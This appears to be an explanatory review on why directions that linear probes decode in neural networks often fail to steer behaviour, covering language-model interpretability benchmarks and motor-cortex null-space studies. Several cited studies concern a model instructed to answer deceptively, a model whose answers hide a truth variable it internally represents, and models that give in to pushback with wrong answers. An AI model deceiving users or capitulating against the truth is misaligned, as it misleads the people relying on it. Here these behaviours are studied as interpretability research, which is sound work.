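# Why decodable directions often fail as steering handles in neural networks

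## Probes, steering and the difference between them

A neural network turns an input into an output through long lists of numbers. Researchers can read these numbers with a linear probe, a simple classifier they fit to predict some variable, such as whether a sentence is true. They can also change the numbers by steering, which means adding a chosen vector while the network runs to see whether the output changes. Often a probe predicts a variable almost perfectly, yet steering along the probe's own direction doesn't change the network's behaviour. Several different facts about a network could produce that result, and telling them apart requires some vocabulary.

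### Activations and the residual stream

Neural networks compute in stages called layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

Most current language models are transformers, whose layers all work on one running vector per token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a fixed vector for the token. Each layer then reads from it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back:

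h(next layer) = h + f(h)

Here f may also depend on other positions, because attention, one of the two kinds of computation in a transformer layer, moves information between tokens. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each word in the vocabulary.

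A direction is a unit vector v in this 4,096-dimensional space. The projection v·h is a number that measures how far the activation h extends along v.

The residual stream is also a bottleneck. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for intervention methods, points out that anything in the input that affects the output must be present in every layer's residual stream, at one token or another. This doesn't establish which token carries it or in what form.

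### Fitting a probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes in their present form and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The method has barely changed since. The analyst runs a trained network on labelled examples, stores the activations h at one layer, and, keeping the network fixed, fits weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b predicts the label. For a yes-or-no variable, a sigmoid turns that number into a probability, and the fit minimises cross-entropy loss. The analyst then scores the probe on held-out examples, because a linear classifier with thousands of dimensions can fit noise in its training examples. A variable is decodable if a probe predicts it well on the held-out examples. The probe's direction is w divided by its length.

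A probe with high accuracy on held-out data may have learned the task from the labels, using the activations only to identify the words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by pairing part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, with a control task in which each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can learn the random tags only by memorising them. On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer made the probe much better at memorising but improved its part-of-speech tagging by only 0.1 percentage points, which is a good argument for keeping probes simple.

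*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word one fixed tag, whereas an English word such as "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. It argues that this makes the control a rather trivial task, unlike natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by how compactly they let one describe the labels, instead of by accuracy alone. This dispute is about what the activations contain, and a variable could meet every criterion proposed in it yet play no part in the network's output.

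### Three ways to intervene

To find out whether something in an activation matters, one has to change it. Three interventions do most of the work. Steering adds a multiple α of a direction. Ablation removes the component along the direction. Interchange takes the component from a second run of the network, on another input, and puts it in place of the first. A two-dimensional toy shows the arithmetic, with h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and a second input whose activation is s = (−1, 2):

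| Intervention | Formula | New activation | New projection on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Steering, α = 3 | h + αv | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| Ablation | h − (v·h)v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Interchange | h + (v·s − v·h)v | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |

Steering shifts every input's activation by the same amount, which the analyst chooses, so the result may be an activation that no real input would produce. The relative dose, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation, gives a rough idea of how disruptive the shift is. In the toy example it is 3/2.24, or 134%, which would be very large in a real model.

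Interchange disrupts the network less, because the new value is one that the network computed for an actual input. It also works on whole activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. A researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves an activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation replacing the original, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so any effect must come from the landmark and not from something the prompts share, such as being in English.

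Copying a whole activation involves no fitting, so the effect is the network's own. But when an analyst trains a direction to have a large effect, that effect is weak evidence about what the network does without intervention. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, used movie reviews to train one direction at the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Interchange along that direction moved the model's verdict 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire review did. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation when the rest of the activation pushes the verdict the other way, and training for a larger effect selects such directions.

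### Decodable, used, steerable

A variable is used if its representation affects the output when the network runs without intervention. It is steerable if steering changes the output as a real change in the variable would. None of the three properties, decodability, use and steerability, implies either of the others.

A variable can be decodable even when the network appears to hardly use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation to test this systematically in BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a probe for a grammatical property, removed its direction from the activations and fitted a new probe to what was left, repeating this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured word prediction. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, against 59.3% for guessing, yet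 after all 36 relevant directions were removed, BERT's word accuracy was 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. The method can detect when a property is used, since removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing equally many random directions left it at 89.7%. However, the directions were removed at the end of the network, so earlier layers may well have used phrase boundaries already. And when BERT had to predict masked words, the task it was trained for, removing the phrase-start directions lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

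Decoding results can mislead neuroscientists in the same way. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) note in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* that a powerful decoder might classify images from recordings of the retina, but this would not mean that the retina's purpose is to classify images.

Networks also use information that a linear probe can't find. Alain and Bengio put probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier. After the first block of layers the probe named the wrong object for 94% of test images; after the last block, for 31%. Everything the last block had to go on came through the first, so the information was there all along in a less convenient form. (They pooled the early activations over the image before fitting, which probably accounts for some of the 94%.)

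*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) gives an example of a variable that a network uses but that is not steerable. Transplanting activations from one run to another confirmed that a site in the network controlled the behaviour. Adding a linear direction at that site had a measurable effect, which grew steadily as more of the direction was added but was not enough to release the behaviour.

A variable can also be steerable in a component of a network where a probe can't decode it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes two directions that can exist in the same component. The "disconnected" direction tracks the variable, but every later component multiplies it by zero. The "dormant" direction stays the same when the variable changes, but moving it would change the output. Adding the dormant direction therefore steers the network, even though the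 network doesn't ordinarily use it to carry the variable. Without the disconnected direction, a probe would find nothing in that component, but adding the dormant direction would still steer the variable.

Interchange can mislead in the same way. An example is interchange along v = (disconnected + dormant)/√2, the diagonal between the two directions. The two inputs differ along v only because they differ along the disconnected direction, but the intervention writes that difference along all of v, including the dormant part. The output then changes as if the analyst had found the variable, but the change comes through a route that the network never uses.

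### Three grades of representation in a robot

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually explicit robotics example of the remaining combination, decodable but not steerable. It studies π0.5, a model that takes camera images, the state of a robot's joints and a written instruction, and produces arm movements. The variable is task progress, defined as the fraction of the task's time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The paper replaces the question of whether the model "represents" progress with three questions of increasing difficulty.

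To test for **weak decodability**, the ordinary standard, an analyst fits a probe and checks its error on held-out data of the same kind. Progress easily meets this standard, since a probe at the earliest layer of the model's language backbone accounted for 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95). But a probe can reach the same score by using a shortcut. If a red mug is the only target object in the data, a probe for "height of the target" may have learned only to follow the red mug.

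**Strong decodability** rules out such shortcuts. To test for it, the analyst changes the part of the input on which the variable depends, so that the right answer changes in a known way, and checks whether the same probe's output changes to match without refitting. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed one noun in the instruction, "pear" to "apple", and kept the images the same. A robot reaching for the pear is making no progress toward the apple, so the probe's output should indicate no progress. The early-layer probe's output hardly changed, apparently because the probe had learned from the images alone. They fitted a second probe, at layer 10, with swapped instructions among its examples. Its output did respond to the swap, but its R² was only 0.33. Calling that strong decodability stretches their definition a little, because the fitting examples already included such swaps. The "no progress"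 label is also a stand-in, as they acknowledge, since nobody measured true progress on the swapped task.

**Steerability** asks whether changing the reading changes the behaviour to match. If the variable ought to change by c, the steered activation is

h + (c / ‖w‖²) w

Adding cw/‖w‖² to the activations, where w is the probe's weight vector, moves the probe's reading by exactly c, because w·w = ‖w‖². No shorter vector would do this. Steering works if the network then acts as it does when the input really has changed. Bhardwaj and colleagues injected a forward jump of one fifth of the task at the earliest layer. Probes at the 17 later layers did not detect the jump, and the robot's movements stayed far from those in the demonstrations at that later point in the task.

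This negative result covers only one direction, one layer and one dose, as Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge. They also steered along the direction of the early-layer probe, which was insensitive to the instruction, whereas the evidence for strong decodability came from the layer-10 probe. The result therefore doesn't show that any single direction passed the harder decoding test and then failed to steer. The vector may also have been the wrong one to add, since the direction from which a variable is best read (its filter) need not be the direction in which activations move when the variable changes (its pattern). Bhardwaj and colleagues go too far in presenting steerability as a test of whether the model uses the signal, because the transplant experiment above found a site that the network does use but that a linear push could not fully control.

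### Sufficient and necessary

Steering tests whether adding a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that neither property implies the other.

If a behaviour requires both signals A and B, A is necessary but not sufficient. Adding A to an input with neither signal doesn't produce the behaviour, but removing A from an input with both stops it. If either signal is enough, A is sufficient but not necessary, so adding it to an input with neither produces the behaviour, while removing it from an input with both has no effect because B is still there. Real networks contain both arrangements, including backup components that become active only when something disables the usual ones. Steering with a variable can therefore fail even when the network needs it, and ablating a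 variable can have no effect even when the network uses it all the time.

Occasionally both tests agree. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer transformers to close nested brackets, a task that requires finding the most recent bracket still open. The single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner was necessary, since blocking it lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. The link's result was also sufficient, since restoring the correct activation just after that attention step in corrupted runs fully recovered performance.

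The results for nesting depth were different in the same networks. A probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but ablating the depth directions did not hurt performance. Further interventions inside the attention computation still suggested that these directions help to direct attention, which is a reason for caution before calling a variable unused. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts evidence as strong only if restoring an activation restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, and the effect carries over to new examples.

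### What counts as a steering failure

The simplest way steering can fail is by having no effect, but a report of no effect needs to state the dose and the baseline. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map perfectly recovered a truth variable from a model's activations, although the model's answers did not reflect it. Steering along that direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any of four doses, which puts the rate of truthful answers below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the largest dose was 8.6% of the typical activation length. The model also gave no truthful answers before steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase.

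An intervention also fails as evidence if random directions have much the same effect. In the amnesic experiments, removing information about grammatical dependencies from BERT reduced word accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%. But the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones reduced accuracy to 12.3%, so most of the drop is not evidence that BERT relies on grammar. Comparison with random directions is the simplest of the controls that a steering claim needs.

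Steering can also change the output in the wrong way, so a good experiment predicts the direction of the change in advance. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad et al., 2021) tested such a prediction by having BERT fill the gap in sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". Pushing the activation towards "this gap is inside the relative clause" should cause errors by making the verb agree with "officers" instead of "skater". In the middle layers, this push raised the probability of error by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite push lowered it by up to 2 points, with little room to lower it further because it started at only 8%. Pushing in random directions produced small changes that did not fit the predictions.

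Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, when it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, to find directions that both a truth probe and the model's output were sensitive to. They then ablated those directions. Across 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, but accuracy did not improve. The directions clearly influence the model's answers, but ablating them failed to make the model honest.

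Finally, steering can change behaviour by damaging the network. For example, it might stop a model from lying only because the model now produces gibberish. Tiwari and colleagues checked for this by counting how many outputs were still a valid "True" or "False" (all of them were) and by measuring how much of the activation they had removed (5.7% of its length, on average). These checks are adequate when the model only has to answer "True" or "False", but a model that writes whole paragraphs or moves an arm can be damaged in many more ways, so it needs broader checks.

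## How often decoding and steering come apart

Estimating how often decodable directions fail to steer takes more than a few striking examples. It requires studies that measure decoding and steering for the same concepts in the same network. Only a handful exist, and they disagree even about whether decoding without steering is more common than steering without decoding. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count as decoding.

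### Good detectors that steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of methods. It covers 500 concepts and two layers in each of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, most methods computed a single direction from 144 example texts, half of which expressed the concept.

Wu and colleagues then tested the direction as both a detector and a steering vector. For detection, they measured how well it separated new texts that expressed the concept from texts that didn't, including decoys that used a related word in another sense. They scored this by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). For steering, they used the direction to try to bring the concept into the model's replies to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each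 reply 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and scored the best one on the other half.

| Method | Where the direction comes from | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
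|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Mean activation with the concept minus mean without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Weights of a fitted classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training to detect and steer at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder, labelled choice | The feature that best detects the concept in the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder, standard | The feature whose published description names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
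| Principal component | The direction of greatest variation among texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | No direction; a request in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means scores more than twice as high at steering. The principal component is a far worse detector than the probe but steers about as well. Choosing an autoencoder feature for its accuracy raises detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but makes steering slightly worse. For these directions, how well a direction detects a concept is a very poor predictor of how well it will steer.

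A single direction can steer at these layers, since ReFT-r1 also uses one direction per concept and scores more than five times as high as the probe. But it reaches that score by training on the steering task, which can find effects that the network doesn't ordinarily use.

Two features of the benchmark make the gap between detection and steering look clearer than it is. Detection was easy enough that a classifier using only word counts, without activations, reached 0.914, so a probe at 0.940 may have found little more than vocabulary. And a low steering score can mean either that the concept never appeared or that it appeared in a garbled or irrelevant reply. Larger doses made the replies less relevant with every method. The doses also weren't matched across methods, because Wu and colleagues scaled each one by the largest reading they had observed along that direction. Trying 14 doses should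 remove most of that problem, but perhaps not all.

Later work on the same benchmark got better results from steering with autoencoder features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the features had done badly because their published descriptions were wrong. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the 50 best matches in each forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. In Gemma-2-9B, steering then came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that had averaged 0.615 in the original comparison, and matched it in several forums. Prompting still did better than steering.

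Jørgensen and Hansen chose the features mostly by what text activated them. One step of the procedure also estimated each feature's effect on the output, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. So a feature that was active on posts about baseball usually made the model write about baseball. This is good evidence that decoding can guide steering, at least for the best 50 matches in a very large dictionary, and for topics simple enough that the prompting scores rose too. But a sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each feature, one that reads it from the activation and another that writes it back. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with the second, so their success doesn't show that steering with the first would work.

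### Are the probes simply too weak?

The gap between decoding and steering may need less explanation than it seems to. A variable can count as decodable when a probe does only slightly better than chance, and we shouldn't expect steering along such a direction to do much.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) argue for this explanation. They studied capitulation, in which a model gives a correct answer, the user objects, and the model switches to a wrong one. Using 568 trivia questions and eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they recorded activations just before the model's second reply. They computed a capitulation direction by subtracting the mean activation when the model kept its answer from the mean when it switched, making the comparison within each question to control for difficulty. They then tested the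 direction on each question in turn, leaving that question out when computing it.

Before collecting data, they set a threshold of 0.70. Three models exceeded it: Qwen2.5-7B at 0.778, Qwen2.5-14B at 0.720 and Llama-3.1-8B at 0.710. No model with fewer than 7 billion parameters reached it. They then ablated the direction at every layer in two of those three models and in one that had not reached the threshold.

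| Model | AUROC | Flips before ablation | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the best-scoring direction had a detectable effect, and it removed about a quarter of the flips. The Qwen2.5-1.5B direction is the clearest example. Its score of 0.632 was well above the 0.580 threshold obtained by shuffling the labels, so researchers testing only for statistical significance would have reported a capitulation direction. The paper concludes that papers reporting probes and papers reporting steering effects are often describing directions of very different quality.

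The warning is sound, but three models are too few to establish the rule. Each score comes from a different network, so any other difference between the networks could explain the pattern. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B also includes a drop of 4.8 points, so the weak direction might have had as large an effect as the strong one. The Llama interval excludes an effect that large. A fourth test, on the 14-billion-parameter model, would have helped, but the researchers had reached their spending limit. They also didn't try adding the direction, which should make the model give in more often.

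The scores may be inflated. Each question was paired once with each kind of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of objection. A direction could therefore score well by tracking the user's wording. Aamir and Bin Adil found signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B. In the first layer, 57% of the attention heads beat their own chance thresholds, even though the network could not yet have computed whether to give in.

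Weak probes can't explain the AxBench result, where the probe scored 0.940 but steered worse than almost every other method. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar gap for failures on medical questions. It also cites work on tool-using agents in which a probe reached 99% but the model still failed to act.

### A direction with a large effect that decodes badly

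The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept both images and text. They subtracted the mean activation at image positions from the mean at text positions, then ablated the resulting axis while the models solved text-only problems.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, ablation at layer 8 alone cut accuracy on a task about the arrangement of coloured objects from 82.2% to 6.5%. Accuracy on a logic task about who is lying rose by 2.0 points. In a separate test against 100 random directions, none matched the effect of the axis. Yet the axis was a poor decoder. When Zhang and colleagues tried to tell from layer 8 whether a prompt came from a navigation task or a true-or-false logic task, they got these results:

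- A probe using the whole activation was right every time.
- Random single directions were right 82.5% of the time on average.
- The axis was right 54.0% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

Random directions distinguish the two tasks so well because the tasks use different words, which affect the activation along almost every direction. An analyst who ranked directions by accuracy would have put the axis near the bottom and missed it.

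The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The axis separates text from images by construction, so it decodes that distinction well, but there was no reason to expect it to separate two text tasks. The navigation task is also an odd choice, because ablation hardly affects it in this model. The axis's score of 0.540 is only 1.5 standard deviations below the average for random directions. The experiment does show that accuracy on a variable the analyst happens to pick is a bad way to search for directions that matter.

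The effect also depended heavily on the type of intervention. Removing the axis at layer 8 severely hurt performance, but adding to it there changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points across a wide range of doses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model already uses the signal at full strength, so adding more doesn't help.

### Steering towards an answer that the logit lens cannot find

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that decoding is easy and steering is hard. It uses function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task without examples. To get one for naming capitals, Nadaf showed the model prompts with 15 correct country–capital pairs and prompts with 15 incorrect pairs, then took the difference in mean activations. Adding this difference to the model's activations on a prompt about a new country, with no examples, should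 make the model name its capital.

Nadaf expected steering to fail for some tasks even though the answer was decodable. The experiment covered 12 tasks in six models, or 72 combinations. Steering counted as a success if the steered model was right more than 10% of the time. Decoding counted as a success if, at some layer, the right word was among the top ten candidates more than 10% of the time.

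| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not decodable | 10 | 1 |

Only 3 of the 72 cases were decodable without being steerable, while 10 were steerable without being decodable. In base Llama-3.1-8B, a function vector added at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, while decoding from the unsteered model never got above 5.6%.

These numbers don't contradict the ones from AxBench, because Nadaf didn't fit a probe. The decoder was the logit lens, which takes an activation from the middle of the network and treats it as if it were the last one:

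scores = W · norm(h)

Here W is the network's output matrix, the linear map that produces its logits, and norm is the rescaling that the network applies just before W. Unlike a probe, the logit lens has no fitted weights, so it can't learn the task from the labels. But it can detect only information that is already in the output format. If layer 10 encodes the identity of a capital in another format, and layers 11 to 32 convert it into a word, a probe could detect it at layer 10 but the logit lens would not.

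The two halves of the experiment also concern different variables. Nadaf used function vectors to change which task the model performs, and the logit lens to look for the answer to one question. A probe trained to tell a prompt about capitals from one about past tenses would almost certainly succeed, since the prompts contain different words, so the variable that Nadaf steered is probably decodable in the ordinary sense. Function vectors seem to specify a task rather than an answer. They worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas answers became readable with the logit lens only at layers 28 to 32. When Nadaf put the vectors through the output matrix, even those that steered with over 90% accuracy mostly gave meaningless word fragments.

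The conference version of *Steerable but Not Decodable* adds stronger decoders. A logit lens with a fitted correction at each layer recovered 1 of 14 cases that had been steerable but not decodable, and a small nonlinear network recovered 5 of 10. No decoder tried recovered the other five, so the choice of decoder explains some of the mismatch but perhaps not all.

The threshold for steering was also low. A task passed if the steered model reached 10% accuracy, even if the unsteered model could already do it. Steering did raise accuracy by an average of 25 to 41 points, depending on the model.

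Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens too and found that decoding and steering go together. Across 24 pairs of answer categories, concepts that the logit lens decoded better were also the ones that steering moved further, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The difference is in the vectors. Billa took the mean activation for prompts with one particular answer, subtracted the mean for the other prompts, and measured how much more probable that answer became. Such a vector has to push towards a word, so it helps if it already lines up with the output matrix. (The correlation is partly built in, since the same matrix produces both measurements. It was also only 0.18, and not significant, across an earlier set of five more varied kinds of task.)

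Billa's results also show that the 3 in 72 figure depends on how powerful the decoder is. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a fitted nonlinear decoder found the right answer more than 70% of the time in all five of those tasks. The logit lens found no right answers there, and steering had no effect. All five tasks therefore count as decodable but not steerable at that layer when the nonlinear decoder is used, but none do when the logit lens is used.

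### A clear success

Output language is among the best examples of a variable that is both decodable and steerable. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and generated about 1.32 million texts. To find the language axis, Srivastav collected activations for thousands of sentences and their translations, computed the main directions of variation, and kept the one that best separated the two languages.

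At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, adding the English-to-Chinese vector made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering from Chinese to English cut the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for the random vector. The effect appeared in all four model families. The models could switch languages without losing the content in tests on meaning and on school science questions.

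The push was five times the average distance between the two languages along the axis. The layers that worked depended on the model and the pair of languages, and strong pushes in late layers made the output repetitive. Srivastav's axis had to separate the languages and also be a direction along which activations vary a lot. He did not steer with a probe's weights, which only have to separate the languages.

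### Which variables steer

Variables that steer well tend to be those the output shows directly, such as the language or topic of a reply. Steering also tends to work for simple tasks that the model can already do. Function vectors for plurals and past tenses reached 82% to 100% accuracy in all six of Nadaf's models. In Billa's experiments, steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

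Steering works less well for variables that would affect the output only through further reasoning. In Billa's tests, steering whether a number was odd or even changed probabilities by less than 0.01. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested a variable from behavioural economics. People take different risks after a loss that is still open than after one they have settled, and a direction in Gemma 3 4B separated prompts describing the two situations. Adding this direction at five different doses did not change the median wager or the median appetite for risk. The average wager rose slightly whether they steered towards "settled" or towards "open". But when they asked the model outright which situation it was looking at, steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. The direction may therefore be a poor handle on the variable, in which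 case the experiment is weak evidence about whether the model uses the variable when it bets.

This division is only a tendency. Giving in to a user is not obviously more complicated than refusing a request, yet Aamir and Bin Adil reduced giving in by a quarter, while earlier work they cite eliminated refusal by ablating a single direction. Variables that show directly in the output are also easier to score, which may make them look easier to steer than they are.

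No one can say what share of decodable variables fail to steer. There is no agreed list of variables to sample from, and researchers choose theirs because they expect steering to work or because a failure would be interesting. The share also depends on the decoder, the threshold for success, the steering strength and the layer, and an average can hide large differences between inputs. Results vary between models too. *Steering off Course* tested three steering methods, including function vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families, and found that many models did not improve and some got worse. In Nadaf's study, steering with the function vector for naming a thing's category gave the right answer 90% of the time in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, but 8.5% of the time in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

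## What a neural population encodes and what downstream circuits read

Neuroscientists distinguish between what a population of neurons encodes and what other circuits read from it. A population encodes a variable if its activity changes with the variable. The circuits that receive its signals respond only to certain combinations of that activity, so changes in other combinations don't affect them. An experimenter recording from the population can decode a variable from either kind of combination, but can't tell from the decoder's accuracy which kind it uses.

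### A linear readout and its null space

The simplest model of a readout is a matrix:

y = Bx

Here x lists the firing rates of n neurons, y lists m outputs, such as muscle forces or the firing rates of downstream neurons, and B holds the weights. A direction v is output-null if Bv = 0. Adding any multiple of v to x leaves y unchanged, because B(x + αv) = Bx + αBv = Bx. The output-null directions form the null space of B. Directions perpendicular to the null space are output-potent, and only the part of x along them affects y.

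Suppose that two neurons drive one muscle, whose force is the sum of their firing rates, so B = (1, 1):

| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Force (sum) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Planning to reach left | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Planning to reach right | 5 | 15 | 20 | −10 |
| Moving | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

A probe can tell the two plans apart perfectly from the difference between the two neurons' activity, which corresponds to the direction (1, −1)/√2. But steering along that direction never changes the force, however large the push, because the rise in one neuron cancels the fall in the other. A push of length 10 along the output-potent direction (1, 1)/√2 raises the force by about 14.

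When n neurons drive a smaller number m of outputs, the null space has at least n − m dimensions. If 1,000 neurons drove the roughly 30 muscles of the arm and hand, at least 970 dimensions would be output-null. A random direction would have, on average, at most 3% of its squared length in the output-potent part.

### Preparing a movement without making it

Motor cortex becomes active well before a movement, in patterns that depend on which movement is coming, yet the muscles stay still. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed that preparatory changes cancel out in the readout, as in the two-neuron example. The standard explanation had been that preparatory activity is a version of movement activity too weak to start a movement.

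They recorded from primary motor cortex and dorsal premotor cortex, a neighbouring area connected to it, while monkeys waited for a signal to reach for a target. They fitted a linear regression that reproduced muscle activity during the movement from the main patterns of neural activity. When they applied the same weights to the waiting period, the predicted muscle activity was very small, because most of the preparatory activity lay in the null space of the weights. Treating primary motor cortex as the output of premotor cortex gave a similar result, which largely explained why preparatory activity is weaker in primary motor cortex.

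In a commentary on the paper, Lebedev (2017) pointed out a conflict with earlier work. Georgopoulos and colleagues had used a very similar task and the same kind of linear readout, and their readout already pointed towards the target during the delay. At least some preparatory activity was therefore output-potent. The difference may come from the monkeys' eyes. Kaufman's monkeys had to look at the centre of the screen while they waited, whereas Georgopoulos's could look at the target. Gaze and attention both affect these neurons, so the "null" activity might partly reflect where the monkey was looking or attending. (Lebedev allows that eye movements may instead have contaminated the earlier results.)

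Lebedev also objected that regression weights are not connections. Neurons and muscles can be correlated because they share an input, and a regression fitted to one phase of a task may fail in another for many reasons. Decoders fitted to forward walking typically fail on backward walking. Recordings alone can't resolve this objection, since nobody in these experiments knew the true B.

The null-space account may not hold for every kind of movement either. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied smooth pursuit, the eye movements that follow a moving object. In the part of monkey frontal cortex that helps control pursuit, preparatory changes in firing rate predicted the later movement, which they take as evidence against the null-space account. They propose that this area's output acts as a gain, multiplying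 the eyes' response to visual motion. Preparation would then cause no movement while the object is still, because there is no response to multiply.

Preparatory activity is useful even when it is output-null. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* compared reaches that monkeys made on cue, at a moment of their own choosing, and almost automatically. The same sequence of preparatory and movement activity occurred in all three, although in the automatic reaches preparation preceded movement activity by only a few tens of milliseconds. This suggests that preparation sets the state from which the circuit generates the movement. A review, *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), likewise describes output-null activity as essential to the computation, although it doesn't drive the muscles directly.

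If activity x changes as x(next) = Ax and the output is Bx, then a push v with Bv = 0 has no effect on the current output, but it changes the next output by BAv, which need not be zero. A push is therefore "output-null" only for a particular readout at a particular time.

### A readout that the experimenter sets

In a brain-computer interface, the readout B is known because the experimenter chooses how a computer converts recorded neural activity into cursor movement. Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, trained three monkeys to move a cursor this way, using 85 to 94 neural units in primary motor cortex (a unit is one neuron or a few that the electrode can't separate). In each session they found the ten dimensions that captured most of the activity the units shared. They used two of those dimensions to set the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity,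 which made the other eight output-null.

Hennig and colleagues studied output-null activity, the activity in those eight dimensions that has no effect on the cursor. They had each monkey learn two mappings, then tried to predict its output-null activity under the second from its activity under the first. Predictions based on the hypothesis that the brain saves energy by choosing the pattern with the fewest spikes had an error of 73.2%, where 0% is a perfect match and 100% a complete mismatch. The hypothesis that output-null activity varies independently of cursor movement also predicted poorly. Predictions were accurate when the researchers assumed that output-null activity is coupled to output-potent activity, so that producing a given cursor movement also changes the pattern in the null dimensions.

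Because of this coupling, a decoder can find a variable that controls the output along a direction that has no effect on the output. Suppose that in the two-neuron example the difference between the neurons always equalled half the force. A probe could then read the force perfectly from the difference, although changing the difference would not change the force. In the monkeys, too, activity in the eight null dimensions carried information about the cursor's movement but could not move the cursor.

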